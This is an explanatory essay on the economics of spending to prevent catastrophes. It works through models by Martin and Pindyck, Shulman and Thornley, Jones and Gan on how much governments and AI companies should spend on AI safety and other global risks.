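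Greater risk aversion can also lead people to spend less on prevention. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, from self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that a more risk-averse person always buys more self-insurance but may buy less self-protection. This is because prevention makes the worst outcome slightly worse: if the disaster happens anyway, the money spent on preventing it is gone too.

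Suppose a business owner has $100 million and could lose $60 million of it. The risk-averse owner in the table has a relative risk aversion, η, of 2.

| Effect of the measure on the chance of the loss | Most a risk-neutral owner would pay | Most a risk-averse owner would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 11% to 1% | $6 million | $12.3 million |
| Falls from 80% to 70% | $6 million | $3.0 million |

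Both measures remove ten percentage points of risk. In the second case, the owner will probably lose the $60 million anyway, have only $40 million left, and badly miss the money already spent on prevention. In this example, the risk-averse owner will pay more than the risk-neutral one for a small reduction in risk if the starting probability is below about 29%, and less if it is above. Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that the threshold is 50% for one simple utility function.

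Most hazards that regulators deal with, including the plant's, are far below either line, so aversion to risk usually supports a larger budget. The effect also disappears if the disaster would kill the person who saved the money. But if a disaster is likely whatever anyone does, cautious people may prefer to keep the money for recovering from it or spend it on making the disaster smaller, so an official can't assume that a more cautious public wants more prevention.

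### Several hazards, one budget

When one budget covers several hazards, the last dollar spent on each should prevent the same amount of harm. Otherwise, moving a dollar to a hazard where it prevents more harm would reduce the total at no extra cost.

Suppose the plant's managers have $30 million to spend on two hazards with expected losses of $200 million and $20 million, and a is $10 million for both. If they split the money equally, $49 million of expected loss remains. If they spend $26.5 million on the larger hazard and $3.5 million on the smaller, $28 million remains. The last dollar spent on either hazard then prevents $1.41 of expected loss, so the total budget is too small.

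Governments often fall far short of this. In 1995 Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues collected cost estimates for more than 500 ways of saving lives in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was about $42,000, with medians of $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost billions of dollars per year of life saved.

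Tengs and Graham followed this in 1996 with a study of 185 measures. They estimated that the country spent $21.4 billion a year on these measures, which prevented 56,700 deaths. They calculated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective of them could have prevented about 60,000 more.

Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman objected that most of the environmental rules in the data had never taken effect, so there was no spending on them to reallocate. Many such rules also prevent illness or protect wildlife, which a count of deaths leaves out. Cost per life saved is also an average, whereas the rule for dividing a budget depends on what the last dollar achieves. At the best budget for the $200 million hazard, the plant's average dollar prevents more than $6 of loss and the last dollar only $1. A programme with a good average may therefore be a poor place to spend more money. These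 objections weaken the figure of 60,000 more than they weaken the case for comparing programmes, since averaging alone is unlikely to produce differences of a hundredfold or more.

### Catastrophes that officials can't assess one at a time

Comparing programmes by what their last dollar achieves works as long as together they cost a small share of society's resources. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) gives an example in which they cost more. Suppose two catastrophes will each halve consumption at some future date, and preventing either one takes 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. With η equal to 2 and no discounting, people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one of them. Each project therefore passes its own cost-benefit test, but society should prevent only one of the catastrophes.

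| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

After paying for one project, people are poorer and giving up a further 35% would hurt them more, so they would give up only another 33% to prevent the second catastrophe.

The hazards also interact in the opposite direction. If only one of the catastrophes existed, people would give up just 33% to prevent it, and the project would fail. The threat of a second catastrophe makes the future poorer, so protecting what remains is more valuable. An analyst who studies one hazard alone can therefore err in either direction, by ignoring the other dangers or the cost of dealing with them.

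Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule. Let w be the largest share of consumption people would give up to prevent a catastrophe, and τ (tau) the share it would actually cost. They convert both to changes in well-being:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that makes

(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

as large as possible. The benefits add up, but the costs multiply. Once society has decided to prevent catastrophe 1, it should also prevent catastrophe 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. Under the ordinary test, B₂/K₂ would only have to exceed 1.

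Starting with the best project and working down the list can also fail. In one of their examples, η is 2 and there are three catastrophes. Preventing the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it. Preventing either of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, which scores 1.33 on the formula. Preventing all three scores 1.37, but preventing only the second and third scores 1.41, so society should leave out the first even though it is the best single project.

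Martin and Pindyck then apply the rule to seven real hazards, with numbers they call rough.

| Catastrophe | Cost of preventing it | Worth, if η is 2 | Prevent it? | Worth, if η is 4 | Prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 15.9% | yes | 30.9% | yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | no | 18.0% | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | yes | 14.1% | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | yes | 7.9% | no |
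| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | yes | 9.6% | yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | yes | 8.2% | no |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | no | 2.0% | no |

All figures are shares of consumption given up permanently. Each project is worth its cost when judged alone, but preventing all seven hazards is never the best choice in the table. With η equal to 4, the amounts people would give up to prevent each hazard separately add up to 91% of consumption, but they would give up only 44% to prevent all seven. Climate changes from "no" to "yes" because people who are more averse to risk give much more weight to a rare but very severe loss.

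The probabilities for terrorism and the virus are largely guesses, and so are several of the costs. Martin and Pindyck treat η as a choice for policymakers, with no single correct value. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the hazards interact than that any government should ignore earthquakes. If η is 1, the hazards don't interact, and the ordinary test gives the right answer for each catastrophe.

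Governments rarely have to choose between preventing a hazard completely and doing nothing, and reducing it partly can be better value. With η equal to 4, people would give up about 21% of consumption to halve the chance of the deadly virus, compared with 31% to remove it.

The chemical plant's managers can ignore this because $20 million is a negligible share of a country's consumption, but a government with many small projects can't always. If each project costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%, the government should stop after 17 projects when η is 2, and after six when η is 4.

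## How much spending do these calculations justify against AI and other global catastrophes?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should pay for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI, which was not among the seven hazards that Martin and Pindyck compared. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, but they count only American lives when judging whether the package is worth its cost.

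### A package for $400 billion

The hazard estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17% over the century, or about 1.85% per decade. An event that killed 5 billion out of 9 billion people would kill five-ninths of Americans if everyone were equally exposed. On these assumptions, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

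| Measures | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences from the 2023 federal budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| More staff and money for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
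| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion. They claim that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value this reduction in four steps:

- Each American's risk of death falls by five-ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
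- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test. It would break even if it reduced the risk by 0.1 × 400/646, or about 0.06 percentage points, which is about 3% of the estimated risk. At the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, it would break even with a reduction of about 0.025 percentage points.

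The usual objection to putting a money value on large shared risks is weak here, because the package involves a small change in risk and a manageable cost for each person. The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and the package reduces each person's risk by about 1 in 1,800. It would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years, which most people could pay without greatly changing how they live.

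### The claimed reduction in risk

The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds that match everything known about this one and differ in whatever is uncertain. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar. The thought experiment makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence, because someone who doubts that the measures work will also doubt that they would prevent a catastrophe in one world out of 1,000. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is 0.5 points, and they give no calculation for that figure either.

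Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for the pandemic measures, which make up about 94% of the itemized cost. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. At about $30 billion a year, the measures would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to about 0.81%. Shulman and Thornley think the measures could easily cut that chance by a fifth, which would put them just past breaking even. The margin may be wider, because the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 deaths and the confirmed US total later passed 1.2 million. This argument also doesn't require estimating the chance of an unprecedented event.

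The AI measures cost too little to affect the result for the whole package, so they need a separate test. Under the same conservative assumptions, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century is about 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about 0.15% of the risk. The superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, which is about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. On that estimate, the spending would have to remove about 3% of the risk.

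The AI measures are therefore worth their cost on both estimates if safety research works even slightly. But if the relevant figure is the superforecasters' estimate of a one-in-a-million risk by 2030, even eliminating that risk would not justify spending $10 billion. The case for spending now depends on whether today's research will still protect people later in the century.

### Jones's model of AI spending

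In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks what share of gross domestic product (GDP) they should spend in total on making it safer. In his earlier work on the AI dilemma, he asked how much risk to accept in return for growth.

He calculates that, at $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies within the next two decades, spending around 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. He also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

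In the model, a person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of the period, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

where V is the value of the life that follows if everyone survives and β discounts the future. At the best budget,

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the well-being gained from the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes

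s / (1 − s) = responsiveness × risk × value of life.

- Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01.
- The risk is the chance of extinction, for which he uses 1%.
- The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. With $10 million and $56,000, it is about 180.

Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so the best budget would be about 1.8% of GDP.

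For his detailed results, he uses the exponential curve from the safety-budget calculations, but assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP removes half of that removable part, so the risk falls from 1% to 0.75%. The danger arrives after ten years. With these baseline numbers, the best budget in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

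The best budget is zero if even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm. This happens, approximately, when

ξ × T × W < 1.

Here ξ (xi) is the fraction of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is the value of removing all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is about 0.6, so the product ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were a tenth as large, the product would be 0.3 and people should spend nothing.

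### What drives the answer

Jones changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly budget, as a share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is avoidable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
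| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Halving the risk has the same effect on the budget as halving the value of a life, because the model multiplies the two. Weak measures justify a small budget because they reduce the risk only slightly. Strong measures also justify less than the baseline, because relatively little spending achieves most of the possible risk reduction.

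Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input from a range. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, the avoidable share from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs in which the best budget was zero fell to 13%. He gave the same figures in slides from August 2025, and in the abstract of his published chapter he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

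The 8.1% isn't the best budget for a real government, which has to choose one budget without knowing the risk or how well spending works. Each run of the model calculates the best budget for a government that knows both. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2%. The best budgets for the two cases, 8.3% and 23.2%, average about 16%. But the expected loss depends on the average risk, 1.25%, for which the best budget in the same model is about 18%. As with the committee that averaged its members' proposals, averaging the budgets gives too low an answer. Uncertainty about how well spending works can move the best budget up or down.

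### Do the benefits cover ten years of costs?

A more serious problem with the baseline result is that people would be paying about four times what the protection is worth to them. Jones values removing all the avoidable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. Spending all of it would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. Even the first dollar prevents only about 40 cents of harm, so at a risk of 1% the ordinary expected-loss rule would justify spending nothing.

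The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. A period in the model lasts ten years, so people who devote 1% of their income to safety pay it in each of ten years. But the model compares that 1% with a value of life expressed in multiples of one year's consumption, which makes safety appear to cost a tenth of what it does.

Correcting the mismatch has the same effect on the baseline as dividing the risk by ten. In the corrected model, the best budget is zero for any risk below about 2.4%. It rises to 8.3% of GDP for a risk of 5% and to the original 15.8% for a risk of 10%. In the main simulations, where the risk never exceeds 2%, a rough calculation suggests that the best budget would be zero in about five runs out of six.

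A large budget may still be right. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If that risk falls within the next ten years, even the corrected model supports spending well over 1% of GDP. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying in an interview at Stanford that a 1% risk is enough to justify a large budget, but the correction undermines that claim.

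A break-even calculation does not depend on the model's assumptions about effectiveness. The table below counts only American lives, valued at $10 million each without discounting, and assumes the catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Yearly spending | Total over ten years | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, the AI item in Shulman and Thornley's package | $10 billion | 0.0003 points |
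| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.03 points |
| $310 billion, or 1% of GDP | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 points |
| $2.5 trillion, or 8.1% of GDP | $25 trillion | 0.8 points |
| $4.9 trillion, or 15.8% of GDP | $49 trillion | 1.5 points |

To be worth its cost, the last budget would have to remove more than the entire baseline risk. The second would have to remove only about 3% of a 1% risk, which is much easier to defend. In his slides, Jones calls the second budget straightforward to justify.

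### What would the money achieve?

Nobody has data on how much catastrophic risk a dollar of safety research removes, and the two calculations assume very different amounts. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves on average. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP saves lives at about $34 million each. $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points on Shulman and Thornley's assumption and by less than 0.005 points on Jones's. Some of that gap could be real, since Shulman and Thornley include pandemic measures with a known track record and Jones considers only AI. But both figures are guesses, and the value of a statistical life is between them, so whether the spending is worth its cost depends on which guess is used.

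Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the model at a conference. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, he says that people knew what they were giving up during the pandemic and which deaths they were trying to prevent, but that the nature of the investment is less clear for AI. He also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. If a measure works by slowing AI down, society also has to wait longer for AI's benefits, and the safety budget doesn't include that loss.

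He also questions the surveys behind the hazard estimates. People tend to overstate small probabilities and remember vivid dangers, and their answers vary with the wording of the question. He quotes critics who think the people running the best-known survey wanted alarming results. These are reasons to lower the estimate. He also asks whether people should allow for ambiguity, which could raise the budget. Using the most pessimistic estimate of the risk does raise the budget, but also using the most pessimistic estimate of how well safety spending works can lower it to zero, as happened at the plant.

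The value of a statistical life is a bigger problem for a national AI budget than for the smaller package, because few people could pay to remove a 1% risk at the same rate as a tiny one. Jones's model partly accounts for this by making each dollar matter more as people consume less. Without that effect, the baseline budget would be about 21% of GDP instead of 15.8%. But the model starts from the same $10 million figure, which researchers estimated from much smaller risks. Lashkari, however, asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Someone who thinks extinction is worse would pay more than the total that people pay to protect themselves.

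Money also takes time to use well. At $1 million a year for each researcher, including computers, 1% of GDP would pay for 310,000 researchers, far more than now work on AI safety. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) worries that $100 billion a year arriving at once could do more harm than good, noting that people in the field already accuse each other of making the risk worse. This concern supports increasing the budget in steps and checking the results, but it applies less to things governments already know how to buy, such as computer security.

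The calculations don't settle who should pay. In a published comment, *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) calls the case for significant investment seemingly "incontrovertible" but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. A national government that counts only its own citizens will spend too little, because it ignores the benefit to people in other countries. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, but it would be worth buying for a group of countries that split the bill. AI companies face the same problem. Gilson reports that Jones describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that the danger will come whether or not it slows down, so it may as well race. Jones suggests that a tax on the chips used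 for AI could pay for safety research.

### How much weight should future generations get?

The calculations so far leave out the people who would never be born if humanity died out. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with the distant future, often consider the loss of these future lives the main reason to prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't base its budget on this, because it would justify far more spending than citizens would accept.

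Suppose an analyst counts a thousand future people for every American alive today, values each at $7 million without discounting, and assumes that a catastrophe would prevent all of them from existing. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth about $2.3 quadrillion, roughly 75 times the yearly output of the United States, instead of $646 billion. A government that used this valuation could justify paying researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that are only slightly dangerous. It could also justify cutting pensions, medical care and parks to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Shulman and Thornley think such a government would soon lose the support of most of its citizens.

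Longtermists can correctly reply that a policy may be right even if voters reject it, but the argument is about what a democratic government can adopt and keep. They can also reply that ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't persuade many voters or politicians either. But officials can use that analysis to decide which measures to fund, while campaigners argue for those measures in other terms.

A government could also give future people some weight without letting their interests override all others. When Jones adds future people equal in number to the current population, his baseline budget nearly doubles, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, but the remaining risk falls only from 0.67% to 0.56%. This fits Shulman and Thornley's claim that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. However, the small difference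 depends on returns to spending that diminish quickly, and Jones's baseline assumes that half the risk can't be removed.

His original figures also show that counting only people alive today doesn't guarantee a budget voters would accept, since few governments could collect an extra 15.8% of GDP for AI safety. Shulman and Thornley's package is acceptable mainly because it is cheap. They also think governments should fund projects that mostly benefit future generations, such as refuges for rebuilding after a disaster, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay. Longtermists could still try to persuade citizens to pay for these projects.

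The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the future is worth as much as longtermists suppose. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he considers a world in which the chance of extinction is r in every century and each century of survival is worth v. The expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) / r.

If the risk r is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If r is 1%, removing this century's risk raises the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because people who survive this century still face the same risk in every later one. A higher estimate of the risk therefore doesn't make removing a given fraction of it more valuable, and it makes the expected future much shorter.

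Defenders of longtermism reply that the danger may be temporary. If r is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, the future after surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries, so removing this century's risk adds 2,000. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a lasting fall is weak. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, risk can fall this way because richer societies spend more on safety, but only under conditions that may not hold.

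In a later paper, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad adds that some longtermist calculations assume a small cut in the total risk over all future time. Over a very long future, even a small cut would require people to keep the risk in each century extremely low. He also criticizes calculations that ignore other sources of extinction or assume that future populations will be as large as possible.

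These objections weaken the argument for unlimited sacrifice, but they hardly affect a calculation that counts only people alive today, because most of the benefit comes within the next few decades. Even if other hazards pose a combined risk of 17% a century, someone who survives an AI disaster is very likely to live out a normal life. Governments can therefore decide on a package like Shulman and Thornley's without settling the value of the distant future.

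### Fixed shares for safety

Several proposals would reserve a share of AI companies' resources for safety without a cost-benefit calculation. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). An example from the AI Futures Project, described in Gan's companion paper, reserves at least 25% of compute (the chips and data centres that run AI systems) for published safety research and 70% for customers, leaving at most 5% for making systems more capable.

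Setting safety spending at a fixed share of research and development is a rule that is easy to state, but it ties the safety budget to the size of the industry instead of to the hazard. If companies spent $100 billion a year on research and development, a third would be $33 billion. Over ten years, that spending would break even if it cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.01 percentage points, counting only American lives at $10 million each. If research budgets doubled, the safety budget would double too, even if the danger had not. The rule makes sense if the danger grows with the amount of research, but the correct share would still depend on how effective safety work is. Companies would also have a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety research, and Gan notes that genuine safety research can also make systems more capable.

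The best-known commitment of this kind failed within a year. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. The two leaders of the team responsible, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get the compute it needed. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20%.

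The pledge would have been modest even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered only the compute the company had already secured. If a company's compute doubles every six months, the original stock is a sixteenth of the total after two years, and a fifth of that stock is 1.25% of the total.

Figures for actual spending are incomplete. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. Rough estimates from 2023 and 2024 put philanthropic funding at around $100 million a year, a thousandth of Jones's $100 billion. These estimates leave out most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and spending has probably grown since. If a government increased the outside funding tenfold, the total would still be only about $1 billion a year. That is the amount in Shulman and Thornley's package, which needs to cut risk by only 0.0003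 points to pay for itself.

### Moving compute to safety research

Giving safety research a larger share of compute leaves less for either customers or capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful. In an unreviewed working paper dated November 2026, Gan compares these two sources. He considers a company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. In this example, the company at full speed takes 18 months to go from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, as in his companion paper.

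A regulator then moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, because early discoveries protect people for longer. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months of average service. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

The policy removes about 48% of the total hazard in both cases, lowering it from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The proportion is the same because Gan assumes that safety knowledge reduces every later danger by a fraction that doesn't depend on its initial size.

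The same assumption explains why the best source of compute doesn't depend on the size of the original danger. Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research each remove some hazard for every unit of service that customers lose. If the original danger is a third as large, both amounts shrink in the same proportion, so whichever source removes more hazard per unit of lost service still does. In the baseline, customers should give up compute if they will get more than 63.5% of all compute after the 18 months. Below that threshold, finishing early is worth less to them, so capability research should give up compute too. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and 75% can therefore agree on where the compute should come from.

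Other inputs do change the threshold. If the regulator lets customers lose 34.5% of their services, the threshold rises to 106.5%. No customer share can reach that level, so capability research is then always the cheaper source. The threshold also depends on how much a cut in research delays progress and how much safety research advances without extra compute. The example may not match a real company. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to purposes other than paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use all the compute it releases.

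How much compute to move still depends on the hazard. If the full-speed chance of catastrophe were only 0.1%, the same policy would lower it by about 0.05 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction would be worth about $1.6 trillion to Americans if the catastrophe would kill everyone, so the policy would be worthwhile unless two months of AI services were worth more. This estimate depends on the productivity of safety research, which Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the extra research removed a hundredth as much hazard, the benefit would be about $16 billion, and customers might well value two months of service at more than that.
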